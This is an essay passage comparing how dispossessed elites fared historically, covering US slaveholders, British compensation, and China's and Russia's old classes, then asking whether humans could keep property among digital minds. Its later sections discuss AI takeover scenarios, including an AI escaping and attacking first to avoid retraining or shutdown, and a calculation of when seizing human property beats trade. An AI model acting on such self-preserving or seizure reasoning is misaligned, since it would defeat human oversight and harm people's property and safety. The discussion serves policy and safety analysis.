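These averages can hide opposite outcomes. If one new democracy ruins its landlords and another protects them, the average effect on inequality may be close to zero. Here, as in South Africa, measures of inequality also don't show whether the rich are still the same people. Countries tend to democratize in bad economic times, so the effects of democracy are hard to separate from those of a recovery.

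### Who is afraid of whom

Some owners have wanted democracy because they feared losing their property without it. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that models in which poor voters tax the rich leave out the danger from autocrats, who also tax and expropriate. In their account, a manufacturer who is growing rich but has no say in government has more to fear from the landed families who control the state than from his own workers. He supports an elected parliament because it can stop the rulers from taking his factory.

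If this is right, countries with a wealthy new business class should democratize more often, and countries where a few families own the land should do so less often. Ansell and Samuels (2015) found both patterns in *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, using income inequality as a sign of a wealthy new business class and land inequality as a sign of concentrated land ownership. Their follow-up, *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, also linked land inequality to the collapse of democracies.

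Such patterns show when regimes changed, but not what anyone feared. Industrialization makes incomes more unequal at first, but also creates cities, newspapers and unions, any of which could bring about democracy. The land data are weak too. *Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) points out that Ansell and Samuels rely on the percentage of farms that are family-sized. If a country has 95 farms of 10 hectares and five estates of 1,000 hectares, 95% of its farms are family-sized, but the five estates cover 84% of the land.

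Albertus instead measured the share of the population that farmed land belonging to employers or landlords. From the 1930s, democracies were more likely to break down where this share was high, which is consistent with landlords opposing them. Around the 1970s, the relationship began to reverse in many countries. Land reform in a neighboring country and civil conflict explained the change better than landowners' growing ability to invest abroad. Landowners had seen dictators in neighboring countries take estates, and apparently decided that democracy was less risky. But they preferred democracies that kept a dictatorship's constitution and strongly protected property.

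### What soldiers could demand

Either the First World War or the wider vote could explain when death duties rose in Britain. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tried to separate the two causes using inheritance tax rates from 1816 to 2000. They compared rate changes in countries that extended the vote, or mobilized much of their population for war, with changes over the same years in countries that did not. Across 19 countries, mass war had a much larger effect than universal suffrage, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

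Income tax followed the same course. *Taxation as Compensation*, in The New Rambler, reports that the top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in rich countries that mobilized for the First World War. The case for taxing the rich to make up for other people's sacrifices lost its force as memories of the wars faded. Scheve and Stasavage say it doesn't apply to wars fought by a small part of the population.

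The effect of mass war also fits the leverage view, because a government that needs millions of willing soldiers has to offer them something. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich have leverage too. In their data on up to 18 countries, mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

Almost all the mass mobilization in these studies comes from two world wars, so there are fewer independent events than the number of countries suggests. Other countries besides Britain also extended the vote around the end of the First World War. Heavy taxes may have seemed fair to voters only because of the war, and the war might have had much less effect if returning soldiers had been unable to vote.

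### The majorities that never got the chance

In these studies, large-scale seizure was more likely when rulers did not need the owners and nobody could stop them. That makes it doubtful that extending the vote is itself the main threat to a former elite's property. Owners' leverage over a government still matters, but the case of Peru's landlords shows that even owners who can bring a government down are safe only if it can't take that power away first. Rulers may resent a court or a supermajority rule less than a family that finances coups, but courts and rules protect owners only as long as rulers obey them.

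However, the democracies in these datasets are not a random sample. Landowners who expected to lose everything tried to prevent democracy, and those who accepted it often wrote the rules first. Suppose landowners in ten countries could write rules that would protect their land under democracy, while those in ten other countries would lose their land to the voters. If landowners block democracy in eight of the second ten, 12 democracies remain, and only two of them take land. A researcher would find that 17% of democracies take land, although the figure would have been 50% if all 20 countries had become democracies.

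The best evidence about the missing cases comes from Albertus and Menaldo, who find that democracy redistributes more when elites were too weak to set terms. Such elites don't necessarily lose everything, because higher taxes and social spending are much more common than seizure. But a group that gives up power after a defeat, with no part in writing the new rules, has little reason to expect to do as well as landowners usually have under democracy.

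## Whether families recover after losing their property

Slaveholders in the American South lost power after their defeat in the Civil War of 1861–65. In 1860, about half of all Southern wealth was legal ownership of people. Emancipation during and after the war ended that ownership, and almost no owners received compensation. Yet Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) found in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* that slaveholders' sons had recovered almost entirely by 1900 and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

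### A planter and his equally rich neighbor

Ager and colleagues measured the families' recovery by comparing white Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Comparing rich slaveholders with poor farmers would have confused the effect of losing slaves with the effect of having been rich.

Suppose two hypothetical households are each worth $20,000. One has $15,000 in slaves and $5,000 in land, and the other has the reverse. Emancipation leaves the first with $5,000 and the second with $15,000. If land prices then fall by 40%, they have $3,000 and $9,000. The war has made both poorer, but the comparison measures only the gap between them, which leaves the first with two-thirds less than the second.

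The 1860 census asked people about their wealth but listed slaveholders on a separate form, and only names connected the two. In their working paper, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) matched about a third of the slaveholders directly, by name and county. They also used surnames as a guide to slave ownership, since people called Barksdale, for example, tended to own more slaves than people called Bentley. They then looked for the same men in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940. They found about one in five of the fathers and sons, which is normal for records this old.

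In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan said that by 1870 slaveholders in general, including those who had owned only one or two people, had lost about 20% more than equally wealthy families, and the largest slaveholders had lost 50% to 70% more. Slave prices had doubled in the 1850s and slaveholders had gained on their neighbors, so they were not already in decline.

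About half of wealth in 1900 came from inheritance. According to the working paper, if parents passed on their advantages only through money, a father's shortfall of 10% to 15% should therefore have left his son 5% to 8% behind. The paper found no general gap of that size.

But the census stopped asking about wealth after 1870, so the sons' wealth is an estimate based on their occupations and where they lived. Two farmers in the same county count as equally rich even if one owns ten times as much land. The evidence that sons ended up in similar positions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up with similar fortunes.

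The slaveholders' sons caught up only with other Southerners, in a region that had become much poorer than the rest of the country. In the working paper's comparison with the North, even Southern families unlikely to have owned slaves had at least 50% less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the Southern fathers' losses remained among their sons in 1900, and about a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

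### Marriage or skills

Ager and colleagues doubt that slaveholders' sons recovered because their fathers were good at business and taught them to be. The slaveholders were compared with families that had been equally rich before the war, and so had probably been about equally capable. In towns, the comparison families were often merchants or manufacturers, who should have had at least as much business sense. Slaveholders in towns lost up to 35% more than the comparison families, but their sons still caught up.

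Experience running a plantation doesn't explain the recovery well either. Driving gangs of slaves was poor preparation for negotiating with tenants who could leave, and sons also recovered in counties that grew little cotton. The families also didn't have fewer children, which would have left more money for each heir.

The remaining explanation is connections. Planters had often used slaves as collateral for loans, so emancipation destroyed their credit along with their wealth. A young man who wanted to open a store or a mill needed a loan, and a relative who had lost less might provide one. Slaveholders' sons were more likely than comparable men to marry slaveholders' daughters, and their fathers-in-law had typically lost less than their own fathers.

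The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers could not identify a wife's father, so they inferred his likely wealth from her first name, birthplace and age. The published paper says only that marriage and elite connections "may have aided" the recovery.

Findings on Southern industrialists also conflict. One study cited in the working paper found that more than 60% of North Carolina's textile mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families. An older study of 254 industrialists across the South concluded that about 80% of the new wealth came from families that had owned no slaves. The older figure would mean that slaveholding families produced only roughly their share of industrialists, since about a fifth of white households had owned slaves.

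Slaveholders also kept their land and much of their political power. The federal government had seized 430,140 acres under an 1862 law but returned them all to the original owners by 1867, according to *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (2021). *Long Shadow of Slavery* finds that men from slave-owning families held more than half the seats in nearly every Texas legislature until the late 1890s. Southern states also passed laws that gave landowners first claim on a tenant's crop.

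Acemoglu and Robinson's model, whose main example is the South, helps explain why planters as a class stayed dominant. It explains less well how slaveholders caught up with landowners who had been as rich but had owned fewer slaves, because the same laws helped those landowners just as much.

### Why Britain paid its slave owners

The British government paid slave owners compensation when it abolished slavery, so they did not have to rebuild from nothing. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 provided £20 million for owners in the colonies, most of them in the Caribbean. That was about 44% of the official valuation of the roughly 800,000 people they held. The act also made most of those people keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices", without wages for most of the week. Protests ended the system in 1838.

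The owners had leverage in London. Some sat in Parliament, and merchants and bankers there had lent heavily against plantations and slaves. The owners argued, as Assadi does, that if Parliament could cancel one kind of legal property without payment, no other kind was safe. Many members who disliked slavery accepted this argument. Compensation came to about 40% of a year's government spending but only about 5% of national income, and the government could borrow most of it.

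Buying out American slaveholders would have cost far more. Ager and colleagues cite an estimate that slaves in the United States were worth $2.7 billion in 1860, more than half of the country's annual output. Paying even 44% of that, the British rate, would have cost about nineteen times what the federal government spent that year. Moderate abolitionists proposed compensation anyway, but slaveholders refused, perhaps hoping for a better offer. The economist Claudia Goldin has argued that the North chose war over a settlement because it underestimated the war's cost.

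An April 1862 law paid slaveholders in Washington, D.C., for the people it freed. Lincoln wanted to make a similar deal with the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but most of their congressmen rejected it that July. Kentucky, one of these states, still had slavery when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in December 1865 without compensating owners. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment prohibited any government in the United States from paying claims for freed slaves.

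Rebellion therefore can't be the only reason American owners went unpaid. British owners, like the Irish landlords who sold under Wyndham's act, settled while the government still needed their consent. Most American owners refused to settle while they had leverage, and after the war they had little left to bargain with. The difference in cost also mattered, but with only two countries to compare, we can't say how much.

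It is also unclear how much the money helped the owners' descendants. A study of the Cape Colony that Ager and colleagues mention found that slaveholders' sons lived shorter lives if their fathers had received less compensation. American slaveholders' sons recovered without compensation, at least in occupation, but the two studies don't really contradict each other because they measure such different things.

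### What the freed people received

Neither government paid the people who had been enslaved. The apprentices' unpaid work in effect helped to compensate their masters. In the United States, according to Collins and Holtkamp (2024), emancipation brought no lasting redistribution of land or wealth, and most Black Southerners began with little besides their ability to work.

The government never carried out wartime proposals to give freed families 40 acres each. In 1880, about 12% of the Black households studied in *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation* owned farmland. The landowners' sons were more likely than Black laborers' sons to be literate and to own a home in 1900, though these advantages were small compared with the gap between Black and white families. Black families whose ancestors were enslaved until the Civil War still have less education, income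 and wealth, on average, than those whose ancestors became free earlier.

Property therefore made some difference to families who had nothing else to pass on. The former owners' sons could lose much of it and still have white relatives with credit, friends in the legislature, and access to jobs closed to Black men.

### The grandchildren of China's landlords

China's Communist Party took more from landowners than the Union did, and it did not let their children recover. During the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, officials gave each rural family a class label, such as landlord, rich peasant or poor peasant. They redistributed more than 40% of the farmland, and activists killed perhaps one or two million landlords. Collectivization then took the land from the peasants who had received it.

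The labels passed from father to child. A landlord's son could be barred from university, the army or the party, and he was an obvious target during the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976. Universities brought back competitive entrance exams in 1977, and the party removed the labels from most landlords and rich peasants in 1979.

*Persistence Despite Revolutions* used these labels to trace what became of the families. It combined archival records of the land reform with census data and a national household survey that asked people about their family's old class. The revolutions largely leveled incomes and education in the short run. But the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling, which would be one extra year if other people average nine.

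The grandchildren could not have inherited the land, because the state had abolished private land ownership. Alesina and co-authors think families passed on knowledge and attitudes instead. The grandchildren are more likely to believe that hard work brings success, and they view markets and education more favorably. Networks of relatives also survived the revolutions and could help the grandchildren find work or raise money.

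This seems to conflict with the American study, which found little role for skills, but the two studies made different comparisons. Ager and colleagues compared rich families with other rich families, so their results would not show the effect of any talent or education that rich people shared. Alesina and co-authors compared the old elite's descendants with everyone else's, so their results would include that effect.

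Other explanations are possible. Families with a bad label could not rely on party connections, so they may have learned to put more effort into school. The survey also leaves out families that died out or fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong. And although the grandchildren's incomes were 16% above other people's, they did not come close to recovering the position of grandparents who had owned much of a village.

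### Russia's educated townspeople

Russia's landowners lost their land in the revolution and never got it back. But Lankina, in *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia*, argues that much of the old social order survived Soviet rule. The "estates" in her title are the legal ranks of imperial Russia: nobles, clergy, merchants, peasants and the *meshchane*, who were townspeople such as artisans, shopkeepers and clerks.

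Many nobles had begun to depend on education before 1917. They lost much of their income from land when the government abolished serfdom in 1861, so they sent their sons to good schools and into salaried professions. The children of merchants and better-off townspeople competed for the same places. By the time the Bolsheviks took power, these groups filled the schools, hospitals and professional associations of Russian towns.

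The new Soviet government could close a ministry, but it still needed doctors and teachers. It took the vote from many former nobles, priests and traders, and often kept their children out of higher education, until it lifted most of these restrictions in the mid-1930s. Terror and exile destroyed many families. Others joined what the Soviet Union called its intelligentsia, roughly anyone with a nonmanual job, and a few former aristocrats became librarians or professors.

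Lankina finds that regions with a larger share of *meshchane* (townspeople) in the 1897 census later had more education, more people in prestigious professions and more entrepreneurs, both under communism and after it. This doesn't prove that the same families held those positions. Those regions also had more schools, and a peasant's daughter who attended one could have become one of the doctors counted later. *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* also uses memoirs, private papers and interviews to follow particular families, but the people who kept such papers were probably among the more successful. The Chinese evidence is better on this point because it identifies individual grandchildren.

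### When descendants could not recover

The table compares the four cases. Only the American and Chinese studies follow families closely enough to measure where the descendants ended up.

| | American South | British colonies | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained power | the Union, then white Southerners again | abolitionist majority in Parliament | Communist Party | Bolsheviks |
| Old owners' leverage | an army until 1865, then land and votes | seats in Parliament, creditors in London | almost none | scarce education |
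| How rulers touched property | freed slaves without payment, left the land | partial payment | seizure | seizure |
| After ten years | land, but much less wealth | cash, some plantations | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| After two generations | level with families once equally rich | no comparable figures | modest lead in income and schooling | probably many in the professions |

The timing of the recoveries suggests that they depended on what the new rulers allowed. White Southerners regained control of their states within about twelve years of the war, and slaveholders' sons grew up with legal advantages. In China, the old elite's children showed little advantage while class labels determined who could study and where people could work. The advantage reappeared among grandchildren who grew up mostly after those rules ended. Both groups also stayed in a society where their relatives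 could help them. Education and business contacts could not help German Jews recover under the Nazis, who shut them out of the economy.

Recovery began with a job, a loan or a marriage, so the descendants also needed something that an employer, lender or spouse wanted. A Soviet hospital had a use for a merchant's daughter who had trained as a doctor, and a cotton broker in Georgia might hire a planter's son because he knew the planters. A large gift of property alone may not make the next generation richer. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give away land taken from the Cherokees, and a study that Ager and colleagues cite found that the winners' sons ended up no richer than other men's.

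## How far these cases apply to humans among digital minds

The grandson of a Chinese landlord could start again because employers had a use for educated men. Humans outnumbered by digital minds might not get that chance, since digital minds could do nearly every job better and more cheaply. Humans would then need to keep the property they already had. Six protections recur in the historical cases, and none worked every time.

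| Protection | Owners it helped | Owners who lacked it, or lost out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Work the new rulers need | large Jewish firms in the first years of Nazi rule | Uganda's Asians |
| An outside power that pays or enforces | Kenya's settlers, foreign merchants in Turkey | Baltic German nobles |
| Somewhere to go | South African companies that moved their listings to London | Zimbabwe's farmers |
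| Allies among the new rulers | settlers who stayed in Kenya | China's landlords |
| Assets that keep their value | Japan's great lords | German savers |
| A legal system shared with the majority | British peers | German Jews |

### Trading with minds that do everything better

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think AIs might find it worthwhile to trade with humans for longer than most people expect. They propose giving capable AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Salib explained the reasoning to Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals has a reason to retrain it or switch it off. That gives the AI a reason to escape and attack first, even though both sides would be better off at peace.

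A treaty between humans and digital minds not to attack each other would not help, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack. But courts could enforce small commercial contracts, such as one in which humans supply computing time in return for a cancer treatment. Each contract benefits both sides, and a war would end all future trade.

This gives an AI a reason for peace only if it expects trade to last. Suppose it gains 1 unit a year from trading with humans and could make a one-time gain of 20 units by seizing everything they own. If there is always a 99% chance that trade will continue for another year, the AI can expect 100 units in total from trade, far more than it would gain by seizure. If the chance is 90%, it can expect only 10, so it would gain more by seizing. An AI that knew when trade would end would attack once fewer than 20 years remained. Salib accepts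 that both sides must think the gains could continue indefinitely, and that the argument fails for an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from a war.

Trade can be worthwhile even if the AI is better at everything. Salib imagines an AI that wants to find prime numbers. Suppose an hour of its computing time can either find 1,000 primes or steer a robot that cleans ten server racks, while a human cleans one rack an hour. The AI cleans ten times as fast, but it finds 100 fewer primes for each rack it cleans. It therefore gains by hiring a human to clean a rack for anything it values less than 100 primes.

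But the wage may be too low to live on, as Filan objected and Salib agreed. If the AI can build another chip and robot for less than it costs to feed the human, it has no reason to pay the human enough to eat. Explaining the job to a human might also take more effort than the work is worth. Assadi avoids this problem by assuming that AIs won't want to hire humans at all, and relies instead on the AIs' fear for their own property.

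Zimbabwe took about two decades to replace its white farmers' expertise. AIs could replace human skills much faster, because once one AI learned a job, all its copies could do it.

### Outside help and somewhere to go

Kenya's settlers could sell their land because Britain was rich, cared about them and was outside the new government's control. If digital minds held most of the power everywhere, humans would have no such country to support them. Rival AI states might protect humans in each other's territory, as foreign consulates protected their own countries' merchants in Turkey, but they would need a reason to do so. Humans and AIs might instead build an AI to enforce their agreements. Assadi warns that the less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect such a machine properly, and humans would be that party.

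Humans would also find it difficult to leave. In one peaceful outcome that Salib and Filan discuss, the AIs take Jupiter and humans keep Earth, so the majority leaves instead of the minority. Some people might join the majority by becoming brain emulations. Assadi suggested to Filan that an emulated person could be upgraded much as an AI can, and so might stay useful. Emulation would help the people who did it, but everyone else would belong to an even smaller minority.

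### Choosing what the majority will want

Humans could have an advantage in finding allies, because they will design at least the first digital minds. Although Pinochet's government could write its successors' constitution, it could not choose what they wanted. Humans might be able to choose what digital minds want, if Shulman and Bostrom's idea of creating minds that want to protect humans works.

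Assadi thinks this is technically possible, at least for now. He told Filan that Anthropic's Claude already seems fond of humans. Filan replied that this is little evidence about models from other companies. Assadi also expects values to drift as people and AIs copy some minds more than others, so he wants property rights as a second protection for when the first one fails.

Training AIs on human values could backfire. Filan suggested that an AI with random goals would be unlikely to hate humans in particular, but one that had absorbed human values might. Assadi doubted this but found it plausible. He worried that even Claude might have picked up enough hostility to China to make a war more likely.

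AIs could also side with human owners out of self-interest. Kenya's ministers defended land titles partly because they had acquired farms themselves, and AIs that owned shares and land would have a similar reason to protect everyone's property rights. But Turkey's Muslim merchants owned the same kinds of property as their Greek neighbors and still bought what those neighbors were forced to sell.

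### Losing the AIs themselves

AI rights would end human ownership of AIs, which might by then be worth a great deal. When Filan asked what humans would own if AIs owned property, Assadi listed land, chip companies, data companies and other firms, but not the AIs. He compared the change to the end of slavery. Investors in AI companies would be in the slaveholders' position, and might lose much of their wealth before any digital majority took their other property.

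Humans might receive compensation. Salib told Filan that an AI could owe its creators 15% or 20% of its revenue until they had earned a fixed maximum return. He thinks an AI might prefer this to never existing. British slave owners received money from taxpayers and years of unpaid work from the people Parliament had freed. The AIs' payments would resemble the unpaid work.

Humans' other shares and land could rise in value with the digital economy, while a pension that pays a fixed sum could lose its value to inflation, as German war bonds did. But the assets that best withstand inflation might also be the most tempting to seize. Digital minds would need energy and places to put computers, so they might want humans' land as much as Japan's tenants wanted their landlords' fields.

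### Copying, speed and cheap living

Britain's peers had decades to adjust as the electorate grew, but digital minds could become a majority much faster. If there were a million of them and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber humans after about 13 months, provided someone could build enough computers.

Speed would also make it hard for humans to take part in politics. While a person slept for eight hours, minds running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through about 333 days. They could debate a new tax, vote on it and begin collecting it before the person woke up.

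Fast copying could also weaken Assadi's argument that AIs will protect obsolete owners because they expect to become obsolete themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that economic pressure might cause older minds to be deleted frequently, since a newer one could earn more on the same hardware. An AI that expected deletion would have no retirement savings to protect. It might campaign for a rule protecting obsolete minds, which could help humans too, but hardware owners would have a reason to oppose it.

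On the other hand, a digital society thousands of times richer than ours might give up almost nothing by letting humans keep everything they own today. The majorities in the historical cases were often poor, and Irish or Zimbabwean farmers could see that owning a neighbor's field would change their lives.

The resources humans use look larger if we count the digital minds they could support instead. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Each person would then use as much energy as 120 digital minds, and 8 billion people would use as much as 960 billion. If there were a quadrillion digital minds, humans would use about 0.1% as much energy as they did. A majority that wanted only to get richer might not bother to take that energy, but one that cared about poor digital minds might feel obliged to redistribute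 it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that many people already accept the cost of protecting expensive minorities, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Assadi argued to Filan that AIs would gain very little from the matter in human bodies, because most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies. This is a better argument against killing humans than against taking their property.

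### Conquest as the better comparison

Some writers on AI risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, compare the arrival of powerful AI to the conquest of less technologically advanced societies. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely take everything. He thinks total seizure is most likely when a much more powerful society suddenly meets another and the two share no legal system. His examples show that total seizure is not the norm, but most of them fit the leverage view better than they fit his.

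Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico in 1521. Hernán Cortés gave Isabel, a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, the right to collect tribute from the town of Tacuba, and some of the family's descendants drew a state pension until the 1930s. The city of Tlaxcala kept its own government and much of its land, but it had fought on the Spanish side. Cortés hanged the last Aztec emperor. Ordinary villagers owed the Spaniards tribute and labor, and lost a great deal of land over the following generations. Assadi told Filan that the Spaniards kept local rulers because this made Mexico easier to run.

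India's princes were useful in a similar way. Britain annexed several of their states in the 1840s and 1850s but largely stopped after the revolt of 1857, in which many princes stayed loyal. Princes still ruled about two-fifths of India's territory in 1947. Assadi notes that the rulers of Hyderabad lost their state only in 1948, after the British had left. Independent India promised the princes yearly payments in its constitution, then abolished the payments by amendment in 1971, by which time the government no longer needed the princes' cooperation.

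In another of Assadi's examples, the Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the farmers would bring in more. The farmers survived because their work produced something to tax. Humans who did no work could pay taxes only from property, which the AIs could take directly instead.

Assadi, who says he is no expert on American policy towards the Cherokees, draws a sharp contrast between Presidents Thomas Jefferson and Andrew Jackson. In his account, Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed, while Jackson broke the treaties. The historical contrast is less sharp than he suggests. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then sell land to pay. He also expected the tribes either to join American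 society or to move west of the Mississippi.

The Cherokees did much of what Jefferson had asked, including farming and adopting a written constitution in 1827. In 1832, the Supreme Court rejected Georgia's claim to govern their territory. The United States still forced most of them out in 1838, under a treaty that only a small faction had signed, and thousands died. By then, they had been dealing with British colonists and Americans for more than a century. This is strong evidence that slow contact and similar laws are not enough to protect a weaker group.

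The removals did have costs for Americans, as Assadi says. The government fought a long and expensive war to remove the Seminoles from Florida. But land taken from other tribes in Alabama and Mississippi became some of the best cotton land in the world, and many planters gained enormously from it, even if the country as a whole lost.

Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of a profitable total seizure. He says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. However, the worst fighting came in the 1820s, about twenty years after the British arrived, when settlers wanted the grasslands for sheep. The colonial government then sent George Augustus Robinson to negotiate, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that the last Tasmanians still fighting agreed to leave in return for promises. About 200 people went to Flinders Island, where fewer than 50 were still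 alive in 1847. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, but they have thousands of living descendants.

Filan argued that conquerors often take part of what a weaker group owns, and that this is sometimes rational. His argument did not depend on total seizure being common. Assadi agreed with him and called Jefferson's plan economically rational, though he did not say it was just. By Assadi's account, the plan might have left the tribes with about 10% of their land.

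Assadi doubts that AIs with property rights would need a war, since they would come to own most of the world's wealth anyway by earning and investing. If humans denied AIs all rights and a war followed, he thinks humans might end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were due but still something. If each person kept a tenth of what they had, a rich investor could still live well, but someone with a small pension could not.

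### How humans treat animals

Filan thinks AI might differ from us more than any human society differs from another, in which case a better comparison may be how humans treat other species. For example, people cut down the forests where sloths live without having anything against sloths.

Assadi answers by citing the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argues that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, we might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Sloths can't negotiate for a reserve either. Humans can talk to AIs and already understand ownership, and Assadi thinks this is enough to set us apart from ants and sloths.

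Filan replied that AIs may develop ways of cooperating that are as far beyond us as trade is beyond ants. For example, an AI might simulate a business partner in a thousand situations to see whether it would commit fraud, and refuse to deal with anyone it couldn't test this way. Assadi thought it might be possible to simulate humans too.

Filan also argued that animals understand that they don't want to die, yet people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't follow any rule against killing, but that hardly explains why people eat so many chickens, which are no danger to them. Being able to communicate makes an agreement possible but gives the stronger side no reason to keep it. The Cherokees could negotiate treaties and keep their side of them, and they still lost their land.

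### Whether AIs can own property in 2026

Assadi's plan depends on AIs joining the human property system before they become much stronger than us. By late 2026 no country appeared to let an AI own property in its own name. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that US law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws barring such recognition. These laws do not settle whether an AI may run a company, which is a legal person and can own property.

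Argentina's government has proposed AI-run companies that could hold assets without having shareholders. A human would still be responsible for the companies' debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The plan was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it unprecedented worldwide.

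A Delaware proposal from July would let an AI manage a company that owns property, but only within a supervised trial. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would have a single member, a person or another legal entity, who must keep it adequately funded. Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, advertises company formation for AI agents in *A jurisdiction for AI agents* and describes its offer as "legal personality, not personhood".

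In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "A-corps", companies that AIs would run but humans would own. The aim is to let courts punish an AI by taking money and computing power it needs. This is hard when an AI can copy itself, split up or vanish, but easier when a registered company holds the assets.

An AI running such a company would have reason to want courts that enforce contracts. But if humans owned the company, the AI would have no savings of its own, so seeing humans robbed would give it less cause to worry about its own future.

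### The limits of historical comparison

People who argue from history usually choose the cases themselves. Beren picked a class that fell behind as the economy grew, Assadi picked a confiscation that wrecked an economy, and Mowshowitz named no cases. Assadi also sets aside some of the worst seizures, such as Jackson's removals and the Holocaust, because he thinks irrational ideologies drove them, while AI risk arguments usually concern AIs that rationally pursue their goals. That is a fair reply to those arguments, but it doesn't establish how safe property is, because the victims of an irrational seizure lose just as much, and Assadi told Filan that he couldn't rule out AIs with nationalist ideologies.

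Even a fairly chosen set of cases would be small. Suppose ten comparable groups lost power and all ten kept their property for sixty years. That would happen about one time in twenty even if each group had a 26% chance of losing everything. The real cases are also not independent, because the world wars and the end of European empires affected many of them at once.

In every case, both sides were human. The old owners and the new rulers aged at the same speed and had one body each, and their children could learn each other's trades or marry. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* includes criticism of Argentina's plan by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He warned that states granting AIs legal personhood could become something with no historical parallel.

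Lessons about incentives should carry over better than lessons about human feelings. Rulers broke promises when doing so became profitable, and any mind that can plan could face the same incentive. Love of parents, fear of old age and resentment of foreigners also strongly affected which human owners kept their property, but it is much less clear that digital minds would have these feelings.
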